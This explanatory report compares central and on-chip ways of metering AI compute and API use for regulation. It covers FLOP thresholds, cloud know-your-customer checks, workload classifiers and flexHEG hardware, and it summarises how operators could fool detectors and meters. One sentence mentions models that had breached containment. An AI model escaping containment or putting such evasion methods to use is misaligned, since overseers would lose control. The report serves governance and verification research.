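# Metering and certifying AI compute and API use: local devices or central issuers

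## What is counted, where the count is kept and who certifies it

Metering AI compute means recording how much computation someone has used to train or run AI models, in a form that another party can rely on. Cloud companies do it to bill customers. Governments have a newer reason to do it, because some laws and proposed treaties attach duties to large amounts of computation. Applying these rules requires measuring the computation, keeping a record and certifying that record. Engineers and policy researchers disagree about whether this should happen on the user's side, in an AI chip (a processor built for AI workloads, such as a data-centre GPU) or a software wallet, or at a cloud company, model provider or public authority that takes part in every use.

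The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The developer then takes on extra duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security. If nobody from the regulator watched the training, an official in Brussels who wants to check whether a company has crossed this threshold depends on what the company sends from its invoices, logs, power bills and model design.

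### From chips and tokens to a number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to calculate the compute figure. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips N by the seconds of use L, the peak speed of each chip H, and the share U of that peak that the chips reached.

C = N × L × H × U

The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. If the chips run at half that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over 23 days on 10,000 chips.

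The other method starts from the design of the model. For many large language models the total is close to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens.

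Both formulas work without a special meter, but they can't settle close cases. The first is weak because it depends on U, which the company knows far better than anyone else. If the company puts U at 35% instead of 50%, the same 5.6 million chip-hours yield 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the model falls below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts any method as long as, in the developer's best judgement, the true total is within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer could therefore report 7.8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was slightly over 10^25.

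A deeper difficulty is that the legal total depends on what the compute was used for. Developers must include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the generation of private synthetic training data. Discarded data counts too, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out evaluations, experiments from which only the staff learned something, the training of auxiliary models, the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one, and recomputation, where a chip repeats work to save memory. Even a flawless FLOP counter on every chip would register all of these operations alike, so someone would still have to classify the work. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips typically perform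 more operations per second at low precision, so the same number of chip-hours can produce quite different totals.

Other units, such as chip-hours and electricity use, are easier to collect but less precise. Cloud providers already log chip-hours for billing, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that each provider's records cover only its own business and miss chips that companies run on their own premises. A chip-hour also counts the same whether the chip is idle or busy. Power meters already exist at every large facility, and big training runs draw heavily and steadily. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for the BLOOM language model, an average of 150 kilowatts. However, a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm, which seems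 a serious gap for a method that might one day trigger an inspection.

For customers who use models through an API (which lets their software send work to a model on a provider's computers), the natural units are requests and tokens. A count of requests treats a one-line question and a 300-page contract as equal. Tokens track length, so they reflect computation better, but the computation per token depends on the model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, so a million tokens from a 100-billion-parameter model take about ten times as much computation as a million from a 10-billion-parameter model, and customers often don't know the model's size. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A token count is suitable for bills and usage limits because it measures what a customer took from a model, but an official in Brussels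 could learn almost nothing from it about how much compute went into training.

### Three choices in one

People arguing about "on-chip" and "cloud" oversight tend to combine three decisions that a designer can make separately: where to measure use, where to keep the running tally, and whose signature makes others accept it. A prepaid electricity meter, for example, measures use and keeps the balance in the customer's home, but it accepts only top-up codes from the utility. Calling the meter local is accurate but leaves out the utility's control over whether the customer continues to get power.

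In centralised accounting, a provider, issuer or regulator keeps the count of AI use and takes part in each use. In distributed accounting, a device or software on the user's side keeps the count and proves facts about it to others. An issuer is the party whose signature makes a licence, credit or certificate valid. Two of the arrangements below depend on an issuer handing out offline licences or usage credits in advance. An offline licence is a signed message that lets a chip do a set amount of work, and it can reach the chip without an internet connection, for example on a memory stick. A usage credit is a prepaid right to make API calls.

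| Arrangement | Where use is measured | Where the tally sits | Whose signature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central records | The provider's billing and monitoring systems | A database at the provider or regulator | The provider's |
| Meters inside chips | A counter in or beside the chip | The chip's protected memory | The chip's, backed by its manufacturer |
| Local meters with issued licences | A counter in or beside the chip | The chip, which counts down an allowance; the issuer logs what it granted | The issuer's, on each licence |
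| Anonymous API credits | The API provider, at each request | The user's wallet holds the balance; the provider lists spent credits | The issuer's, on credits it cannot later recognise |

Central records are the only scheme that is central in every column of the table. A chip that keeps its own tally still needs a manufacturer to vouch that it is genuine. With issued licences, the chip does all the counting but a central issuer grants permission, so the issuer can stop a chip it has no connection to by withholding the next licence. With anonymous credits, by contrast, the provider measures use and the user holds the balance.

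The official in Brussels works with the most local arrangement of all, in which the developer takes the measurement, keeps the count and certifies it. Distributed accounting also requires a way to prove the figure to others, which this arrangement lacks.

### The tools

The cryptography in these proposals is mostly standard, and a handful of parts recur.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing one digit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a company sends the regulator a hash of its training log every evening, it can keep the log itself secret, but an inspector who later asks for the file can detect whether the company rewrote Tuesday's entries on Friday.

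A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular company or chip. A signature establishes who vouches for a figure, though people sometimes assume it proves more. Developers send their AI Act notifications through a platform named EU SEND, which, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what they submit, but these protections don't show whether a FLOP estimate is correct.

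Secure boot and attestation use signatures to check a machine's software. When a chip with secure boot starts up, code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon checks the signature on the next piece of code before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it. This keeps out unapproved software, such as metering code altered to skip every second operation in its count. Attestation lets an outsider confirm which software is running. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The chip hashes its software, adds the random number and perhaps a counter reading, and signs the bundle with a private key that is never supposed to leave the chip. The outsider checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Anyone who extracts the key can use an ordinary computer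 to produce a validly signed answer with any counter reading they choose.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the running case, the company could commit to its daily totals by publishing a hash of each total combined with random padding, which prevents anyone from guessing the total. It could then prove that the hidden totals add up to less than 10^25 without disclosing any of them. The proof covers only the totals in the log, so it would still check out if the company kept a second log or ran a cluster that nobody metered. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore replace the disclosure of a record, but some other mechanism has to ensure that the record is accurate and complete.

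A blind signature is a signature on a message the signer cannot see. It is usually compared to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the issuer never reads. In the version that uses RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the issuer has a public modulus n, a public exponent e and a private exponent d. The user hashes a credit's serial number to get h, picks a random number r, and sends the issuer h × r^e. The issuer raises this to the power d. Because the two exponents undo each other, the result is h^d × r, with all arithmetic modulo n. The user divides by r to get h^d, a valid RSA signature on h. The issuer saw h only in scrambled form, so when the credit comes back, the issuer cannot tell which user it belonged to.

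Anyone can copy a digital credit, and there is no account to debit, so a user could spend the same credit twice. Providers prevent this double-spending with a nullifier, a one-time number that the user reveals when spending a credit. The provider keeps a list of nullifiers and refuses any credit whose number is already on it. In the simplest designs, the nullifier is the credit's serial number. In designs with zero-knowledge proofs, the user's software derives the nullifier from a secret and proves that it did so correctly. All servers that accept the credits have to consult the same list, or divide the credits so that each server has its own, so even the most private of the four arrangements keeps a central part.

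### Who needs the count

Billing is the oldest use of metering and the most reliable, because customers complain about overcharges and undercharging costs the provider money. The incentives change when the count is used to enforce a legal threshold. A developer near the threshold would prefer a low count, and its cloud provider has little reason to insist on a higher one.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China by chip performance, which can be checked at the point of sale. But whether the restriction achieves its purpose depends on monitoring and enforcement after the sale, which are mostly missing today. According to Ansari, the controls assume that someone can verify the end use, notice diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. The controls provide no way to do any of this. A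 trustworthy meter would help verify end use, and location checks would help detect diversion.

Metering and certification are hardest under a treaty, because a government will not trust a rival's figures about itself or open its own data centres to the rival's engineers. Ansari's survey of proposals includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine caps on FLOP with offline licences and chip registries. All of these proposals depend on metering or verification hardware that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need.

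The count already matters for legal thresholds. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the EU text as of 27 July 2026, keeps the presumption threshold at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher figure when Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed other parts of the act but kept the duties on general-purpose models on schedule,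 as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main run begins and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. A developer that does not notify risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without its cooperation. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office can now request technical documentation, run evaluations and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information.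 The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes questions about models that had breached containment and does not mention compute totals.

The United States had a comparable rule for less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). These thresholds applied until the department set its own. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at the Commission's peak figure, and at full speed such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve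 days. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. This was the only provision under which someone other than the developer would have reported on a training run.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Under its successor in this field, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, agencies are to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities rather than by compute, using classified benchmarks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review that follows as voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that nothing in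 the order authorises mandatory licensing of models.

The thresholds on both sides of the Atlantic have therefore relied on figures that developers calculate themselves. Ansari, who also examined Britain's voluntary scheme, found that none of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn that self-reports may become less reliable as the incentive to obscure them grows. They propose using cloud providers as a second source, since providers' ordinary business data can indicate what type of work a customer ran and how much compute it used. Providers are not always independent of developers, however, because some leading AI companies run their own data centres and others have exclusive partnerships with their cloud provider.

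## The case for central records at cloud and API providers

Heim and colleagues base their case on cloud companies' bills, which already show which AI chips each customer rents, how many and for how long. A regulator could check the figures developers report against these records without anyone having to design a new chip or replace the millions already in use. Customers can give a false name or purpose, but Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for them to alter the hardware and hours on their bills.

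Governments already rely on airlines to verify passengers' identities and keep records of them, and on banks to report suspicious payments. Far fewer companies can host the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) than can open a bank account, and each host typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator would deal with only a few firms.

A cloud company can also end a customer's access at any moment, whereas a seller who has exported a chip cannot recall it or control its use. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that this difference allows narrower rules than a ban on chip sales, and that the provider can apply them without looking at the customer's code or data.

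Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is fair for chip-hours, but a FLOP figure takes more work.

### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

Heim and colleagues call the conversion compute accounting. The simplest version uses the formula from the Commission's hardware-based method: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reached). Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second, for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) and runs them at 40% utilisation.

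1,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

The invoice lists the chip type, the number of chips and the hours. Utilisation is usually an assumption, and any error in it causes the same percentage error in the compute total.

| Utilisation over 30 days | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
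| 100% | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

If the provider assumes 40% utilisation and the truth is 30% or 50%, the total is off by a quarter of the reported figure, just within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts from developers. This hardly matters for the customer with 1,000 chips, because even at an impossible 100% utilisation, the month's work comes to about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider can tell from the invoice alone that this customer stayed below it. The customer with 10,000 chips crosses the threshold if utilisation is above roughly 39%, and the provider can't tell from the invoice whether it was.

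These estimates are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues illustrate the former US threshold of 10^26 operations with about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the Commission's peak figure for that chip, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold.

A provider can replace the assumed utilisation with measurements. AI chips contain performance counters that log, for example, the number of instructions executed, and some providers already record how busy each chip's cores are. Providers can also estimate utilisation from the flow of data to and from a chip's memory, or from its power draw. Power draw doesn't rise in simple proportion to the work done, so engineers have to calibrate it for each type of device. Providers can see less when customers rent "bare metal" machines, because those customers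 run all the software on them. The provider still controls the network and the billing clock, but not the software that reads the chip.

Even an accurate total for a customer can exceed the training compute of a model, because developers also use compute for experiments, restarts and refinements. Egan and Heim estimate that the whole process may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. The customer billed for 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with a quarter of that. A provider can show quite easily that a customer stayed below a threshold, but it needs to know what the chips were doing to show that a particular model crossed it.

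### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers before serving them. Egan and Heim borrow the rules from banking and would apply them only to customers above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at the level of the leading models of the day. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would also ask what the compute is for and whether the customer plans to sublet any of it. It would then check the answers against government registries and sanctions lists, and report customers who fit a government-defined high-risk profile. Such a profile might cover companies whose funding is unclear or that ask for far more compute than current leading models need.

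Often nobody knows exactly how much compute a project will use, so the provider also has to keep a running count. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the customer running 10,000 chips at 40% utilization would set off the first warning on day 15 and the second on day 24, and reach the threshold on day 29. If the identity checks were still incomplete then, the provider would cut off access.

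Egan and Heim expect few cases to get that far. Rentals on this scale cost tens of millions of dollars, and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team that wants to know whether they can pay. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it from the start, because frontier training uses orders of magnitude more compute than ordinary work.

The banking precedent gives some reason for caution. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Complying with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim reply that a compute scheme would affect only a small number of customers at a few large companies. That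 was a good argument in 2023, when only a handful of models had used as much compute as GPT-4, but it weakens each year that the threshold stays the same, as the EU's has. Egan and Heim foresaw this and asked for regular reviews of the threshold.

Identity checks also reveal little about what a customer is doing. A customer can claim to be serving a chatbot while training a model, and the provider can't simply inspect the work to check. Cloud companies promise not to, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of the chip to prevent inspection.

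### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means trying to infer what a job is from its outward signs. The crudest sign is the order itself, since a customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably wants to train something large. Once under way, a big training run tends to keep its chips at a fairly constant load. The chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic passes between the cluster and the internet. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such readings already to optimise their services. Under the proposal, the customer would declare the purpose of a large job, and software would compare the declaration with the readings and send doubtful cases to staff.

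Advocates of central records often cite a 95% accuracy in identifying which neural network a job was training, measured on a cluster at MIT. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran 3,430 AI training jobs on the cluster and labelled each one by hand. The jobs covered ten kinds of neural network in 26 variants, all on Nvidia V100 GPUs. For *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained standard classifiers on seven readings from each GPU, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The best classifiers reached at least that accuracy on recordings they had not seen.

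The classifiers identified which neural network a job was running. Every job in the data was AI training, so they never had to tell training from inference or from a weather simulation. Ansari describes the result as accuracy in identifying AI training, which the experiment did not measure. The test was also easy, because the researchers chose the software themselves and nobody was trying to hide what they were running. Weiss and colleagues apparently divided the recordings by GPU and not by job, so two GPUs working on the same job could end up on both sides of the test, which would inflate the score. The result does show that simple readings carry a lot of information about a job. Heim and colleagues, who cite the figure in support of their proposal, warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to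 a regulator.

In a newer experiment, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether GPU readings can distinguish training from other work, which is the distinction regulators care about. They made about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200 used in data centres. They took nine standard readings once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the work. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, missing about 1% of the training and wrongly flagging about 3% of the other work. If those errors were spread evenly, a provider checking 1,000 customers who only run inference would raise about 30 false alarms and need people to follow them up.

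Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later. Over five rounds, they invented disguises and retrained the classifier on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. Some slowed the chip down, some imitated cryptocurrency mining, and others mixed small amounts of training into ordinary inference. When they withheld one family from the classifier's training and then tested it on that family, accuracy averaged 95.2% against evaders without access to the internals of an earlier version of the classifier. Against evaders with that access, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. The hardest case mixed inference with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that updates a small add-on to the model and uses relatively few computing resources.

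Training is hard to disguise as inference because it takes about three times as much computation for the same text. An evader can spread the extra energy use over time but can't avoid it. Disguises that involved several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because large models need thousands of GPUs, though the experiments used no more than eight.

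All of this assumes honest readings, and the cloud has an advantage in getting them. A customer who rents a virtual machine controls only the software inside it. The provider runs the layer underneath and can take the readings itself, so the party doing the measuring has no model of its own to hide.

### How an API company counts

Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of compute providers. These companies also keep central records, and theirs are more detailed than a cloud company's.

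A customer who opens an account with an API provider receives an API key, a long secret string that the customer's software sends with every request. The provider's server uses the key to find the account and checks that it is active, has credit and is within its limits. It splits the incoming text into tokens and counts them, runs the model, and counts the output tokens as the model generates them. It then logs the time, the account, the model, the two token counts and usually the network address the request came from. The provider calculates the charge from the token counts. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.1 cents.

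Rate limits cap how fast an account can use the service. One common method, called a token bucket, gives each account an allowance that refills at a steady rate. An account limited to 60,000 tokens a minute might regain 1,000 every second, up to a maximum of 60,000. After a quiet minute the customer can use all 60,000 at once, but the server then refuses further requests until enough of the allowance has come back. To enforce the limit, the servers have to share an up-to-date count for each account, so the API company keeps a central record that it checks before each request and updates afterward.

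A company can use these records to detect many kinds of misuse. If a key that normally handles a few hundred requests a day from Madrid suddenly handles 50,000 from another continent, someone has probably stolen it. A dozen new accounts that share a payment card may belong to one person trying to get around a limit. A customer who sends hundreds of thousands of similar questions on every school subject may be collecting answers to train a rival model. Companies that also store the text of requests can search it for misuse, though this reduces customers' privacy. In each case, the company can disable the keys involved so that further requests with them fail.

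The records are much less useful for compute thresholds. The company knows the size of its own models, so it can convert tokens to FLOP. At two operations per parameter per token, a business that processes two billion tokens a month with a 100-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10^20 FLOP a month, and would need 25,000 months to reach 10^25. A KYC rule with a threshold set for training would therefore miss practically every API customer, including the dangerous ones. A rule aimed at misuse of finished models would have to be based on what customers do with them.

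An API key identifies an account, not a person, so a reseller with a thousand clients may look like one very busy customer. Customers also have to trust the provider for part of the bill. They can count the tokens in the text they sent and received if the provider publishes its method of splitting text into tokens. But some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers may charge for that reasoning as output without showing all of it, in which case only the provider can count the hidden tokens.

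### Developers that own their data centres

Trust in the record-keeper is a larger problem in training. When a developer uses its own data centre, there is no invoice and no second company keeps records. Heim and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty. They would extend the same duties to in-house computing, so that a company couldn't escape them by calling its use internal, but the developer would still be reporting on itself. Close partnerships between developers and providers raise similar doubts, since both companies profit when the model succeeds and so have reason to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest remedies including licences for providers, a whistleblower scheme, direct inspections and limits on the partnerships. Developers who spread their work over several independent providers pose a separate problem, because each provider sees only its own part.

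Chip readings are much less useful in a developer's own building because, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the operator's own software collects them. The operator could record the readings from a permitted job and play them back while a hidden one runs. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, as an inspector might. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. However, an inspector using this method needs physical access to the machines, and probably a continuous presence on the site.

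One meter on a building's power supply would be far less intrusive. During training, chips typically alternate about once a second between heavy computation and the lighter work of exchanging results, so the whole facility's power draw pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this pulse even as its rhythm drifts. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1% of inference workloads.

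The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding training from the detector. Only one worked: varying the amount of work in each step wildly, which concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, which would be expensive for a company already spending tens of millions of dollars on a run.

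These figures begin to supply the false-alarm rates that Ansari found missing. However, Kimpson and colleagues generated all their power data from a mathematical model, so the rates in a real data centre could be quite different. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector. Even with a perfect detector of this kind, an inspector would learn only that training was under way. Power draw tracks computation too loosely to give the FLOP total, which would still have to come from the operator's logs or from the chips themselves.

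## The case for meters inside AI chips

An operator's own logs would not be enough to verify compliance with a treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Neither would believe the other's figures, and engineers who checked the other side's logs would also learn how it builds its models.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a device to each AI chip. The device would have access to the work in detail, check it against the rule on the spot, and release only a signed result, such as a statement that a particular model took less than 10^27 FLOP to train. An inspector whom both sides trusted could also look at everything and report only whether each had kept to the limit, but they think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers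 would trust with such access.

This argument applies mainly to international agreements. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) accept that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries inside one country. In the companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the design's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. Petrie and colleagues also concede that states with enough trust in each other might not need the design, because ordinary inspections would be enough.

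The proposal therefore suits two governments that distrust each other too much to open their data centres fully but will still let each other examine their chip designs and monitor the factories that make the devices. Both conditions can hold, since a component's design reveals much less than a training log does. But the device only shifts the need for trust to the design and the factory.

The original idea was more ambitious. In *flexHEG*, a talk given in February, Dalrymple (2025) described hardware that would protect its owner's secrets and offer nobody a covert channel for surveillance. In the full vision, the device would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. By April, in a report with Petrie, Aarne and Ammann, Dalrymple had judged key parts of this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect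 malicious intent. Nobody could reasonably trust a new device to be flawless, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally, and they would need a register of chips and their owners to do so.

### Performance counters and secure meters

Ansari notes that the performance counters in Nvidia's H100 already measure FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, data sent over its links and power draw. To find out why a program runs slowly, engineers set a counter to zero, run the program and read the result. A developer who wanted to hide a training run could reset the counter the same way.

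*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "secure meter" for a counter outside the user's control. It would reset only under agreed conditions, for example when the chip receives a new licence. It should be able to count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, data leaving the chip and use of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in AI training.

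To record a lifetime total, the meter must also keep its reading when the chip is off. Flash memory holds data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, while an AI chip performs around 10^15 operations a second. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the running count in fast memory and copying it to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy to save the final reading if the power failed. Without it, an operator who cut the power just before each hourly save could erase nearly an hour of work from the count every time, or about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP on an H100 at the European Commission's peak figure. A cheaper chip could omit the capacitor and round its count up at every start, which would make the total less exact but remove the incentive to cut the power.

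The chip then signs the reading, as it does in attestation. Engineers have to protect the wiring between the meter and the signing module as carefully as the private key, because the module signs any number it receives, even a false one.

Reusing the existing performance counters would cost the least, but Ansari considers it the weakest option against a determined cheat because firmware can access the counters. He would use it only for domestic rules and cooperative providers. Even with perfect secure meters, a run on 10,000 chips would produce 10,000 readings, and someone would still have to work out which operations went into which model.

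### The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the interlock

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are an attempt to check an AI chip's activity against agreed rules automatically. The design adds a guarantee processor, which monitors the chip and does the checking, and a secure enclosure around both the chip and the processor.

The guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip because nobody outside Nvidia can fully inspect an H100, whose 80 billion transistors contain the company's trade secrets. A small processor that only does checks can have a public design. Petrie and Aarne suggest that outside experts could cut open randomly chosen samples and compare them with that design. A server could also carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer, so that one sabotaged processor could not approve a false result alone.

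The processor can be small because it doesn't have to repeat all the AI chip's work. If the developer's software declares that the chip multiplied two large matrices, the guarantee processor can recompute a few randomly chosen parts of the answer. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's capacity, though they think less might be enough.

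The rules are "flexible" because the guarantee processor holds them as software that can be updated. It accepts a new version only if enough parties on a fixed list sign it, for instance four out of six governments. The owner can use the processor only for verification, so that it signs statements about past work and blocks nothing. It can also enforce a rule, for example by stopping any training run that reaches a set FLOP total.

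These two uses call for different enclosures. Verification only requires that opening the enclosure leave traces an inspector will find. For enforcement, the enclosure must disable the chip as soon as someone breaks in, because a government that has decided to leave a treaty openly won't care about traces. How well any enclosure can withstand a state's engineers is a serious question, but everyday operation causes problems too. A current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. Chips also fail. Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but technicians will want to open it more often.

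A guarantee processor attached to the side of a server depends on what other components send it, so it can receive false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an interlock, a component placed on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip. The interlock encrypts outgoing data and gives the key only to the guarantee processors of approved chips. This prevents an operator from secretly joining two clusters with a cable, because the receiving chips could not decrypt the traffic. The interlock also authenticates each message, so nobody can alter it in transit undetected.

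The closer the interlock sits to the chip's core, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic would take about 75 operations per byte, which they compare with the H100's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Position of the interlock on an H100 | Data rate | Encryption work as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its own memory | about 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
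| On NVLink, which joins nearby chips | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| On the PCIe connection towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The last position is the most practical for outsiders because it already holds a replaceable part, the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Modern cards handle up to 800 gigabits a second and contain encryption hardware and a programmable processor. Amazon already uses its own cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart.

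However, the 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. An interlock in the card would therefore have to treat a group of linked chips as one unit, with a single count and an enclosure around all of them. Petrie and colleagues seem to have this in mind for early versions, in which a custom card would serve an entire server or a small group of servers.

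### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power for inference and 20% for training, when the whole data centre is training one model. The chips' meters would show the same total either way. A developer could also describe successive stages of one long run as several unrelated runs.

Their algorithm deals with this by recording which computations could have influenced each piece of data. The record travels with the data from chip to chip.

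1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to empty its memory, then on again. Results from earlier work cannot carry over uncounted.
2. Each interlock creates a new session ID for its chip and sets that ID's counter to zero. The counter rises as the chip works. At this point the interlock's log has one entry, for its own chip.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts a copy of its entire log in front of the data.
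4. The receiving interlock reads this log and adds any sources missing from its own. For a source that appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the metered system, for example as finished model weights, it can carry a signed certificate containing the log.

If L(s) is the receiving chip's count for source s, and M(s) is the count in the incoming message, the merging rule is

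L(s) ← max(L(s), M(s))

with a missing entry treated as zero. The total behind a result is the sum of L(s) over all sources. Taking the maximum is correct because both numbers are readings of the same counter at different times, and the higher one already includes the lower. A repeated or delayed message does no harm either, since merging an old reading changes nothing.

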